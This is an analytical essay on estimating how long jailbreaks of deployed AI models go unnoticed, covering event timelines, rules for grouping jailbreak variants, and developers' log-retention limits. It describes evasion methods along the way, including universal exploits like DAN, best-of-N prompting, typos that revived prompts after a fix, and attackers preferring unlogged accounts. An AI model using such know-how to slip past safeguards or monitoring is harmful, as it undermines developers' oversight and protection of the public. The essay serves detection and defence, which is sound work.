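# Estimating How Long a Jailbreak Was Exploited Before the Developer Detected It

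## The dates in a jailbreak's life and why the gaps between them matter

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets an AI model to give help its developer built it to refuse. Developers train models to refuse requests for, say, bomb-making instructions. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous, but people find ways past both. When a developer discovers a jailbreak, it usually does not know how long other people had already been using it. That period is the discovery lag. No developer appears to have published an estimate of it for a model in public use, so any figure has to come from indirect evidence.

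A jailbreak is universal if it works across many different harmful requests, and narrow if it works for only one or a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text from ChatGPT's early days. Users could add it to almost any forbidden request, such as one about cyberattacks, weapons or sex, and get an answer. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. The reusable part of the prompt is the exploit, and the harmful request a user puts into it is the payload.

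A jailbreak can be more or less universal. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an early version of the company's classifiers. Of the 339 participants who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours each. So a jailbreak can exist in a partial form for some time before it becomes universal, which is when developers worry about it most.

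### Eight dates

The table sets out the events that matter, with dates from an invented case.

| Event | What happens | Invented date |
|---|---|---|
| First working version | Someone has a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards | 10 February, on an older model |
| Model release | The developer opens the new model to users | 1 March |
| First use | Someone succeeds with the jailbreak on the new model | 20 March |
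| First harmful use | Someone uses it in earnest, to get help with doing harm | 2 April |
| Public posting | Someone publishes it | 15 May |
| Report | Someone tells the developer | 20 May |
| Recognition | The developer first grasps that the jailbreak works | 28 May |
| Fix | The developer's changes block it | 4 June |

Real cases need not follow this order, and some of the events may never happen. A working jailbreak can be older than the model it works on. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tests it on every new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that eleven of them worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release. The count is 0DIN's own, and 0DIN sells scanning tools, but the point holds even if the exact number is wrong. New jailbreaks can also follow a release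 quickly. CNAS reports that AISI found a universal one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to attack it.

First use means the earliest success against a given deployed model, so it cannot come before that model's release. The time from release to recognition is therefore always available as an upper bound on the lag. In the invented case, the bound is 88 days, from 1 March to 28 May. The bound is most useful for new models and nearly useless for a model that has been on sale for a year. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access on 12 June, so any jailbreak it recognised in those first days can have had a lag of at most three days on that model.

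A working version may also sit unused. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a researcher's blog post, models an attacker who can use a jailbreak today or save it for a more capable model. Suppose the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, and its value to the attacker grows by one unit each time model capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

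$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

and the best wait is *h*/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that comes out negative. With the post's figure of 4.3 months for τ, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should wait about 13 months, while one whose jailbreak has a half-life under three months should use it at once. This is a model of what a patient attacker would do, and the post offers no count of how many attackers are patient. It does show why the date of the first working version is a poor stand-in for the date of first use. While the attacker waits there is nothing for the developer to notice.

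A jailbreak's first use and its publication can also fall on different dates. Software security researchers already keep such dates separate. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of software vulnerabilities, records the dates when each flaw was published, when public evidence of its exploitation first appeared, and when code for exploiting it first became public. The last two dates are only loosely linked, since many flaws with public exploit code are never used in attacks and many attacks rely on code that nobody publishes. The first attack may also have come before the first public evidence of exploitation. Similarly, people may have used a jailbreak before it appeared on a forum.

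The gap between report and recognition can be long. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with screenshots of answers that included guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether anyone at the company read the message, so the date of the report does not establish when the developer knew.

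### Discovery lag, time to fix and exposure

Write *F* for the date of first use, *D* for the detection date (the day of recognition, whether it came from the developer's own monitoring or from an outside report) and *X* for the date of the fix. Then

$$\underbrace{X - F}_{\text{total exposure}} = \underbrace{(D - F)}_{\text{discovery lag}} + \underbrace{(X - D)}_{\text{time to fix}}$$

In the invented case, the discovery lag is 69 days, the time to fix is 7 days and total exposure is 76 days. A developer that treated the public posting as the start would get a lag of 13 days, and one that counted from the report would get 8.

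Developers talk mostly about the second term, the time they take to fix a jailbreak they already know about. Anthropic states that it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that attacks exposing a more fundamental weakness may take weeks to months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish time-to-fix statistics for every model. This would improve openness but would not reveal the discovery lag, because a developer could fix every jailbreak within a week of detecting it, however long detection took.

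Sometimes there is no lag, because the developer or someone working with it finds the jailbreak first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states the aim of finding and fixing major jailbreaks before malicious actors can use them, and the lag measures how far a developer falls short of that aim.

### How much time a developer has to notice

The most explicit answer to how long a lag is too long comes from a hypothetical example. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument an imaginary developer might give for releasing a dangerous but well-guarded model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one argues that the model does not raise expected large-scale harm above some threshold. It focuses on novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend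 more than two weeks on an attempt to cause such harm.

The argument rests on what they call an uplift model. For any deployment *A*, whether no assistant, an unguarded one or a guarded one, the annual risk is

$$R(A) = a\,D_s \int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, *D*ₛ the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that novices are willing to put in, and *p*ₐ(*t*) the probability that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. Uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose a novice needs *r*/*Q* days to work through *r* requests with an unguarded assistant, and getting those requests past the safeguards costs a further *E*(*r*) days. Then the novice reaches the same chance of success only after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. Paid attackers, known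 as a red team, supply the estimate of *E*(*r*) by trying to break the safeguards against the clock. A universal jailbreak, in these terms, shrinks *E*(*r*) to almost nothing.

Clymer and colleagues then simulate a universal jailbreak appearing in the middle of a deployment. Attempts start at random dates, and on a chosen day the safeguards fail completely. From then on, every ongoing attempt keeps its progress and advances as fast as it would with an unguarded assistant. Averaged over many runs, risk is flat at first, rises after the jailbreak appears, and levels off at a higher level. In their illustrative run, risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer has committed to correcting a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in the extreme case, restricting access, and Clymer and colleagues conclude that this is soon enough.

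A one-month response is short enough only if the developer notices the jailbreak in time. Risk reaches the threshold after three months, so the developer has about two months to notice. The paper is not quite consistent about what the month covers. In the main claim, it starts when the developer identifies the risk, but in a footnote it is the time needed to "notice and mitigate". Under the footnote's definition, the developer has promised to do both within a month and has two months to spare. Either way, noticing and fixing together have to take less than three months. A developer that can fix a jailbreak in ten days would have about eighty days to notice it. If the fix needs three months of new engineering, there is no time left for noticing, and only restricting access would keep risk below the threshold. The imaginary developer also patches jailbreaks daily, but this does not help it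 notice a new one sooner, because it patches only jailbreaks it has already identified.

Nobody should carry the two months over to a real model. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and describe the one-month response time as arbitrary. The three months come out of the inputs, and the pseudo-code for the simulation shows which ones matter:

- How fast an attempt's chance of success grows with an unguarded assistant, and how long novices persist. These set the speed of the climb.
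- How far novices had already got under the working safeguards, since they keep that progress when the jailbreak arrives.
- The number of attempts per year and the damage from each success. These scale the whole curve up or down.
- Where the threshold lies relative to the two plateaus.

The result can be very sensitive to the last two. In another invented example, risk starts at half the threshold, rises linearly for nine months and levels off at twice the threshold, so it crosses the threshold after three months. With 50% more attempts, risk starts at three quarters of the threshold and levels off at three times the threshold, so it crosses after one month. A developer that needs a month to respond would then have no time left for detection.

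The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts. If news of a working jailbreak draws people in, the real window is shorter. The window is longer if the jailbreak spreads slowly, because the simulation gives it to every novice on the same day. A discovery lag starts with the first success by anyone, who may tell nobody, so one person could use a private jailbreak for six months without changing total risk much. A jailbreak posted on a busy forum is much closer to the simulated case, and the two months would then run roughly from the posting.

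The most important assumption, though, is that serious harm takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month's response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such cases as an open problem. Anthropic's actual threat model for biological, chemical and similar weapons makes the same assumption, since it expects an attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Anthropic admits some uncertainty about this, because someone might extract a good plan quickly and then carry it out over months without the model's help. Even a lag of a few days could then be too long, since the developer would be cutting off access that the attacker no longer needed.

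### One lag or many

A developer may want to know how long one particular jailbreak was in use before they noticed it, or how long jailbreaks usually go unnoticed. The first answer is a single duration, or more often a range, which the developer needs to decide how far back to look for harm and which accounts to examine. The second is a distribution showing what share of jailbreaks are detected within a week, within two months, or after a year. A safety case needs this distribution because its claims cover jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

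Averages are not much use for that promise. If nine jailbreaks have a lag of a week and a tenth has a lag of eight months, the median is a week and the mean is about a month. Both are within the two-month limit, but the tenth jailbreak has exceeded it by six months. The longest lags are the ones that matter, and they are also the hardest to see. Jailbreaks that the developer has never detected are missing from its records, and if attackers use their best ones sparingly, as *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests they might, the missing ones are unlikely to resemble the rest.

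Carefully dated detection lags from enough past jailbreaks start to form a distribution, which gives a starting estimate for a new jailbreak whose early history is lost. The less the new jailbreak resembles the earlier ones, the less reliable that estimate is. A jailbreak that takes months of expert work, for example, may have little in common with one that any user can paste in.

The developer's logs are the most direct evidence of first use, but they only go back as far as the developer keeps them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its monitoring as "subject to retention and privacy constraints". Public forums, web archives and bug bounty reports can each show that a jailbreak existed by a certain day. Where there are no records, statistical methods can help with the estimate. They can use overlaps between independent discoveries, handle dates known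 only within bounds, and trace growth curves back towards their start. The results can be compared with lags measured in software security, and a developer can plant test jailbreaks to see how quickly its staff notice them.

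## What counts as the first use of a jailbreak

In the invented case above, first use fell on 20 March. That date depends on which earlier prompts the developer counts as the same jailbreak, and it has to decide this before it opens its logs. People copy, shorten, translate and combine jailbreaks, so the prompt in a report may have dozens of close variants. A matching rule sets how similar two prompts must be to belong to the same jailbreak family. First use is the earliest time a prompt in that family succeeded on the model in question.

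### Four matching rules

Suppose five related prompts succeeded on the model released on 1 March, and the last is the one the developer later received in a report.

| Prompt | Date | Relation to the reported prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March | A stranger's prompt that relies on the same trick in different words |
| B | 11 March | An earlier version with much of the same wording |
| C | 20 March | The finished exploit with a mild payload |
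| D | 2 April | The finished exploit with a seriously harmful payload |
| E | 15 May | The reported prompt itself, exploit and payload together |

The developer recognised the jailbreak on 28 May. Its discovery lag under each rule is as follows.

| Matching rule | Prompts in the family | First use | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | E | 15 May | 13 days |
| Same exploit, any payload | C, D, E | 20 March | 69 days |
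| Similar wording or meaning | B, C, D, E | 11 March | 78 days |
| Same underlying technique | A, B, C, D, E | 3 March | 86 days |

Every row uses the same logs, but the longest lag is more than six times the shortest. Each broader rule counts everything the narrower ones count, so it can move the first use earlier but never later.

The easiest rule to apply is that two prompts are the same jailbreak only if their text is identical, because a computer can check this without human judgement. But the rule would count prompts D and E as different jailbreaks even though only their payloads differ, and even an extra space would separate two prompts. It therefore dates the first use of one exact string, which helps mainly with tracing who copied a prompt after someone published it.

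The same-exploit rule applies regardless of the payload. Universal exploits often circulate with a blank for the payload, as Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) describe in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, a study of how jailbreak detectors become outdated. Bug bounty programmes already test whether a jailbreak can be reused with different payloads. An early programme at Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. 0DIN now requires submitters to show that their jailbreak works in at least two of the areas of harm 0DIN tests.

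Piet and colleagues also automate the test. Their Active Monitoring method splits a suspicious prompt into a possible exploit and a payload, attaches the exploit to other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. A developer could use the same splitting step to compare old exploits with a new one. The step is less useful for narrow jailbreaks, where the trick may lie in the phrasing of a single request, leaving no separate exploit to compare. It also does not suit attacks that build up over a long conversation, which Piet and colleagues exclude from their study.

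### Similar wording and meaning

A rule based on similarity needs a way to measure it and a threshold. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, applied one to 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common way to convert this distance *d* into a similarity between 0 and 1 is

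$$s(x,y) = 1 - \frac{d(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

where |*x*| is the length of text *x*. Shen and colleagues linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which kept 0.457% of all possible links, or about 4,500 out of 986,000. They then ran the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. It found 131 groups, which they call communities, and about nine in ten of these had fewer than nine prompts. Three other algorithms, run on the same links, found 127, 130 and 140.

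The choice of algorithm therefore made little difference to the number of groups. The threshold could matter more. Shen and colleagues chose 0.5 after looking at the spread of similarities, but had no independent record of who had copied from whom to check that choice. In the invented lineage, suppose prompt B has a similarity of 0.7 to the finished exploit, and prompt A has a similarity of 0.4 to prompt B. With a threshold of 0.5, the family starts on 11 March. Raising the threshold to 0.8 excludes prompt B and moves first use to 20 March, while lowering it to 0.35 includes prompt A and moves it back to 3 March.

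Something similar could happen with the real prompts. "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", is a leading keyword in four of the eleven largest communities. The earliest of the four starts on 8 January 2023 and the latest on 9 March. If a lower threshold merged them, the latest community's start date would move 60 days earlier. With Louvain, a lower threshold is not guaranteed to move start dates earlier, because the algorithm can redraw its groups when new links appear. If a family is instead defined as every prompt connected by a chain of links, a lower threshold can only merge families and move their start dates earlier.

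A chain can also link versions of a jailbreak that have little in common, because each version may closely resemble the one before it while the first and last differ greatly. Jailbreaks do drift like this. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels largely solved the problem, which suggests that the jailbreaks changed in small steps. A developer therefore has to decide whether each prompt in the family must resemble the reported prompt or only the prompt closest to it.

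Payloads can also distort the measurement. Suppose two logged prompts share a 300-character exploit but have unrelated 700-character payloads. Only 30% of the text is certain to match, so the pair's similarity score could fall below a threshold of 0.5 even though the exploit is identical. The developer should remove the payloads before comparing prompts.

Comparing prompts by meaning instead of wording catches translations and rewrites, but it also catches innocent prompts. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests for ChatGPT to play a character. A loose matching rule would include ordinary role-play in the family, and only the requirement of a harmful answer would exclude it.

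Such errors matter most at the beginning of a family's history, because first use is the date of the earliest matched prompt. A single wrong match there changes the start date, while a later one does not. Shen and colleagues relied largely on users' own tags to decide which prompts were jailbreaks. Three people who checked a sample of 400 prompts agreed with one another almost perfectly, but Piet and colleagues, who reused the data, call its labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand. The 131 communities are good evidence that jailbreaks come in families, but weaker evidence of when any one family began.

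Malware researchers have better tools for tracing descent. *MalTree* (2026) arranges 103,883 malware samples in a family tree and uses details of their code to distinguish descendants from programs that only borrowed a component. Overall similarity can mislead. MooBot, a descendant of the Mirai malware, scores low on similarity to it, but distinctive function names confirm the link. An odd phrase or an invented character's name might similarly show that one jailbreak descends from another. But prompts are much shorter than programs, and two strangers can easily come up with the same phrase.

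### Same underlying technique

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly groups jailbreaks by how they work, not by which were copied from which. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) put each prompt in exactly one category according to how it manipulates the model. Their scheme, written for the industry consortium MLCommons, has seventeen categories at its most detailed level.

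Even categories like these can be too broad for dating first use. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attempts from a challenge to jailbreak a model into seven families. One of them, impersonation and fictional scenarios, accounts for 696 dialogues, or 51% of the total. Someone is likely to succeed with a technique that common within hours of a model's release. Its first-use date would then be close to the release date and would barely tighten the upper bound the developer already had. In the invented lineage, the technique rule gives 3 March for a model released on 1 March.

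A shared technique also doesn't imply a shared origin. *DEFEAT* (2026) groups ransomware by how it reads and writes files, and each group contains samples from an average of seven named families. Similarly, whoever wrote the other prompts may not have written prompt A or even seen it.

A developer can use a nested scheme and record a first-use date for each level instead of choosing one level. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy* nests techniques inside strategies and strategies inside categories, and *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (2026) describes methods that similarly nest variants inside families.

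### Which uses count

After settling on the jailbreak family, the developer must decide which events in the family's history count as uses. Failed attempts are the earliest candidates, but they should not count when measuring exposure, because most attempts fail. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, sorted about 2.2 million public conversations and counted 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks and 36,288 successful ones. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, even the most effective family worked only 17.2% of the time. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that supervise AI models, includes jailbreak patterns whether or not they work, but it does so because a filter should block anything that looks dangerous.

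Investigators also need to define success. Creo and colleagues count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's and the model's messages as toxic. This works for millions of conversations, but it would count an exchange of insults and miss a politely worded recipe for a nerve agent. Shen and colleagues require the model to answer the question, so a general description of the topic does not count. Automated judges make mistakes under either definition. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that their judge tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. A person should therefore check the earliest apparent success before investigators record its date as the first use.

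The date of first use can depend on what counts as a jailbreak, as the disagreement over Claude Fable 5 shows. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic called this a minor jailbreak. It replied that weaker models could do the same, and that the requests fell within a safety margin of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. If minor jailbreaks count, first use on Fable 5 came no later than 12 June 2026, when the US government acted on the Amazon report, but if only universal ones count, it had not happened by 30 June, when Anthropic stated that nobody had yet found one.

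A jailbreak's first success can count as its first use even if the user meant no harm. Creo and colleagues ignore users' intentions because they are hard to measure, and a developer looking at old logs has the same difficulty. The developer can exclude its own staff and invited testers, since it knows their accounts. It can also exclude successes on systems that were never on sale. For example, the 2025 challenge to Anthropic's early classifiers ran on a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. But an outside hobbyist's success, even if the hobbyist tells nobody, shows that anyone with the same prompt could already get past the safeguards. In the invented lineage, prompt C comes from such a hobbyist, and prompt D is the first harmful use. The lag is 69 days from prompt C and 56 days from prompt D,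 and the developer may want both figures.

Jailbreaks can carry over to new models, as eleven did to Fable 5 on the day of its release. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one Discord user who quickly carried prompts over from GPT-3.5 to newer models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model carried over to another 75% of the time if the two shared a base model (the version before further training), and about 60% of the time if they did not. A success on an old model in February therefore does not establish that the jailbreak worked on a new one in March. The developer needs a logged success on the new model, or at least a test of the old prompt on it. That date shows how long the new model was exposed, but the date of first success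 on any model is still worth keeping because it shows how long attackers have had the jailbreak.

### Jailbreaks that return after a fix

A jailbreak can stop working and then start again in a slightly different form. Shen and colleagues tried their main set of prompts on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 0.685 on the March version, 0.671 on June's and 0.103 on November's. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question was inside one of the old jailbreaks, so they suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

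They then introduced random typos into 1%, 5% and 10% of the words, which raised the success rate of the best prompt from 0.477 to 0.517, 0.778 and 0.857. The average across prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.269 and 0.388, then fell to 0.279. These figures describe one safeguard in 2023 and cannot be applied to current ones. A fix aimed at particular wording can leave the exploit usable, which matters for dating a jailbreak. Under the identical-text rule, each misspelt copy would be a new jailbreak with a new first use. A similarity threshold of 0.5 would keep the copies in the old family, since a typo in one word out of ten changes very little of the text.

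Suppose the developer fixes its jailbreak on 4 June, a reworded version succeeds on 18 June, and the developer notices the new version on 2 July. Counting from the original first use gives a lag of 104 days, but this includes a week in which the developer already knew about the jailbreak and two weeks in which the fix worked. Counting from 18 June gives 14 days, which better measures how fast the developer noticed the return. It seems best to keep the family's original start date and record a separate episode each time the jailbreak comes back.

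That only works if the fix closed the gap. If the altered version had already succeeded in May, the June fix was incomplete and there is one long episode. Partial fixes complicate this. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need. Whether one of those answers starts a new episode again depends on what counts as success.

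### Is the date arbitrary?

The same logs can give a lag of 13 days or 86 days, depending on what counts as first use, so a developer might seem free to report whatever lag it likes. If so, first use is not a fact about the jailbreak, and there is little point in estimating it.

The objection has limited force because once the developer has specified the family, the model and the standard of success, the first use has a date that does not depend on anyone's preferences. The developer may lack the evidence to find that date, but the definition still holds. The rule must be precise enough for two people to apply it in the same way. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues require definitions of this kind for their categories because disagreements between annotators make results hard to compare. "Similar meaning" is not precise enough unless it comes with a measure of similarity and a threshold.

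The objection is partly right, because a developer that searches its logs before picking a rule can choose the one that gives the shortest lag. It should write the rule down before searching, and also report the date of first use under the next broader rule. In the invented case, it would report a lag of 69 days for the same exploit and 78 days for similar wording, so readers could see that the choice of rule changes the estimate by only nine days.

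The choice of rule should follow from the decision the developer has to make:

- **Deciding which accounts to investigate.** Similar wording is the better rule here. A false match costs some staff time, while a missed variant may mean a missed attacker.
- **Judging whether a fix is broad enough.** This calls for the technique rule, since a fix that stops one prompt may leave its relatives working. Maple and colleagues want developers to show that their fixes deal with whole classes of attack.
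- **Measuring the discovery lag for a safety case.** The same-exploit rule fits best, because the danger in Clymer and colleagues' simulation begins when a reusable jailbreak becomes available, whatever anyone asks with it.

Companies already fit their definitions to their purposes. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes general bypasses of its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains relative to the tools available at the time. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, in December 2021, when no other tool could. Finding it today would get the lowest rating, because every scanner now detects the flaw. So a developer looking for the first *serious* use of a jailbreak should judge each past success against the tools that existed then,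 or it may dismiss an early use that was dangerous when it happened.

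## How long developers keep logs, and what they never record

Once the developer has settled on a matching rule, it can search whatever logs it has kept for early uses. In the invented case, the jailbreak was first used on 20 March and the developer recognised it on 28 May. If the developer deletes prompts after 30 days, its logs start on 28 April, and the records from the first 39 days are already gone.

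### Current retention periods

Many businesses use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it prompts. Anthropic deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days unless the law or the enforcement of its usage policy requires longer, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Consumers' chats stay in their history until they delete them, and Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to clear deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It keeps conversations much longer if its automated safety systems flag them as violations.

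Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a 55-day retention period for the Gemini API. Magic Mirror Security's *Gemini FAQs*, a vendor's guide, lists several retention settings that users of the consumer Gemini app can choose from. In 2025, OpenAI's stated limit was 30 days, both for keeping API logs and for clearing chats that ChatGPT users had deleted.

| Record | How long the developer keeps it |
|---|---|
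| Anthropic, API text | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, consumer chats after the user deletes them | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, consumer chats the user allows it to train on | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| Anthropic, text of flagged conversations | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, classifier scores of flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |
| Google, Gemini API text | 55 days |
| Google, consumer Gemini chats with history on | 3, 18 or 36 months, or indefinitely |
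| OpenAI, API text (2025 terms) | Up to 30 days |

Some business customers have zero-retention terms, under which the developer does not store their prompts and answers. Anthropic offers these terms to eligible organisations. Retention is set separately for each workspace, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains, so a company can have both logged and unlogged traffic. Customers of Google's enterprise platform must take several steps to reach zero retention, one of which, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, is dealing with the prompt logs kept for abuse monitoring.

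### The Fable 5 rule and its revision

Anthropic withdrew zero retention for Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, when it released them in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30 days of storage on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Anthropic said this was because some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works.

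Business customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Eligible customers can have zero retention until the system is ready.

| Date | Terms for Anthropic's most capable models |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch with 30-day retention for all customers |
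| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic announces customer-held storage and temporary zero retention for eligible customers |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 launches on the same terms |
| 31 December 2026 | The temporary offer is due to end on Amazon's platforms |

The title of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the September change, which the article describes as a retreat. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default minimum retention period for all these models, and the temporary exemption is mainly for customers' own internal applications.

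The important change for dating a jailbreak is who holds the logs. Under the new system, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic and sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff review them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers also set their own retention periods, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. OpenAI announced a similar scheme in August. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps the Fable 5.1 prompts sent through its Bedrock service and does not have to share them with Anthropic. A developer looking for the first use of a jailbreak on its newest model may therefore need help from cloud companies and hundreds of customers, whose logs go back different lengths of time.

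### How missing logs distort the date

Suppose the developer stops deleting logs on the day it recognises the jailbreak. If *W* is the retention window, *F* the date of first use and *D* the detection date, then the lag it measures from its logs satisfies

$$L_{\text{measured}} \le \min(D - F,\; W)$$

A measured lag can't be longer than the log window. In the earlier example, nine jailbreaks had a lag of a week and one had a lag of eight months. A 30-day window cuts the eight months to 30 days at most, and the mean falls from about a month to about nine days. The jailbreak that should worry the developer most then looks fairly ordinary. The window also limits what a developer can claim in a safety case. In Clymer and colleagues' illustrative simulation, the developer had about two months to notice a universal jailbreak. Logs that cover 30 or 55 days could sometimes show that a developer noticed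 a jailbreak within that time, but never that it took longer.

If matching prompts appear from the first day of the logs, the jailbreak is probably older than the logs, and the measured lag is a minimum. If the first three weeks of logs contain no matching prompts, the jailbreak was more likely first used during the period the logs cover, though someone who used it once a month could leave the same pattern. A later section covers the statistics of dates known only within bounds.

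Logs also keep expiring while the developer decides what to do. In the invented case, the report arrived on 20 May, and the developer took another eight days to recognize the jailbreak. If it had stopped deleting logs when the report arrived, they would have gone back to 20 April instead of 28 April. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 lets the company keep text that is part of a safety investigation. It makes sense to use such an exception as soon as a credible report arrives, before anyone has confirmed it.

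Searching sooner does not help with zero-retention traffic, because the text was never stored. The developer can only say that it found no earlier use *in the traffic it logs*. Zero-retention customers are probably mostly banks, hospitals and similar organizations with little interest in jailbreaks, but attackers can steal their credentials, and Anthropic reports that some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved this. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also has a reason to prefer an account that leaves no text behind. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still run on this traffic, but a successful jailbreak may get past them.

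Developers keep flagged conversations longer than others, but relying on them also makes first use look later than it was. After a few months, the only API text left from a jailbreak's early days may be what the detectors of the time flagged. Suppose people use a jailbreak once a day, and each use has an independent chance *q* of being flagged. The first flagged use then comes, on average, 1/*q* − 1 days after the first use. That is 19 days if the detectors flag 5% of uses and 99 days if they flag 1%.

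Even this is optimistic, because the chance probably varies between uses. Detectors catch clumsy versions more easily than polished ones, and when a blocking classifier flags a prompt, it usually stops it too. Many of the surviving conversations will therefore be failed attempts, which do not count as first use. The developer first deletes conversations in which the jailbreak worked without being flagged, which are the uses that best fit the definition.

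### What is left after the text is deleted

Developers keep classifier scores longest, but the scores are little help in identifying which jailbreak someone used. A high score from last October shows that a classifier rated a conversation as probably harmful. The cause could be the jailbreak under investigation, another jailbreak, or a user who asked for something forbidden and got a refusal. Scores are more useful for an account that the developer already suspects, since they can show when its behaviour changed.

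The seven-year retention of scores may also now cover fewer conversations. In an older version of *How long do you store personal data?*, Anthropic promised to keep scores for seven years "for all products". The current version mentions only flagged conversations. If Anthropic's practice changed with the wording, it no longer keeps the low and middling scores of unflagged conversations that long, and those are the conversations where an undetected jailbreak would be.

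A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file or text. Identical texts give identical hashes, so a developer could delete a prompt, keep its hash and date, and later check whether a newly discovered jailbreak matches. Developers already use hashes to detect known images of child abuse. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* attributes 12,614 of the 15,079 child safety reports it made in the first half of 2026 to hash matching. No developer appears to have described using hashes to find out when a jailbreak was first used.

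An ordinary hash of a whole prompt would not help much, because changing one character changes the hash completely, so a developer could apply only the identical-text rule. In the invented lineage, this method would find the reported prompt on 15 May but miss the same exploit on 20 March, because the payload was different. A developer could instead hash short overlapping pieces of each prompt. Two prompts with the same exploit would then share many hashes, whatever their payloads. But anyone who can guess a sentence could check it against the hashes to test whether a customer wrote it. The hashes are therefore a kind of retained data, and customers with zero-retention terms might reasonably refuse them.

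The opening date in an account's records is the earliest date its user could have used the jailbreak from that account. If the developer also keeps request counts, a burst of several hundred requests in an hour would be consistent with a best-of-N attack. But the developer needs the model's answer to establish that an attempt succeeded.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

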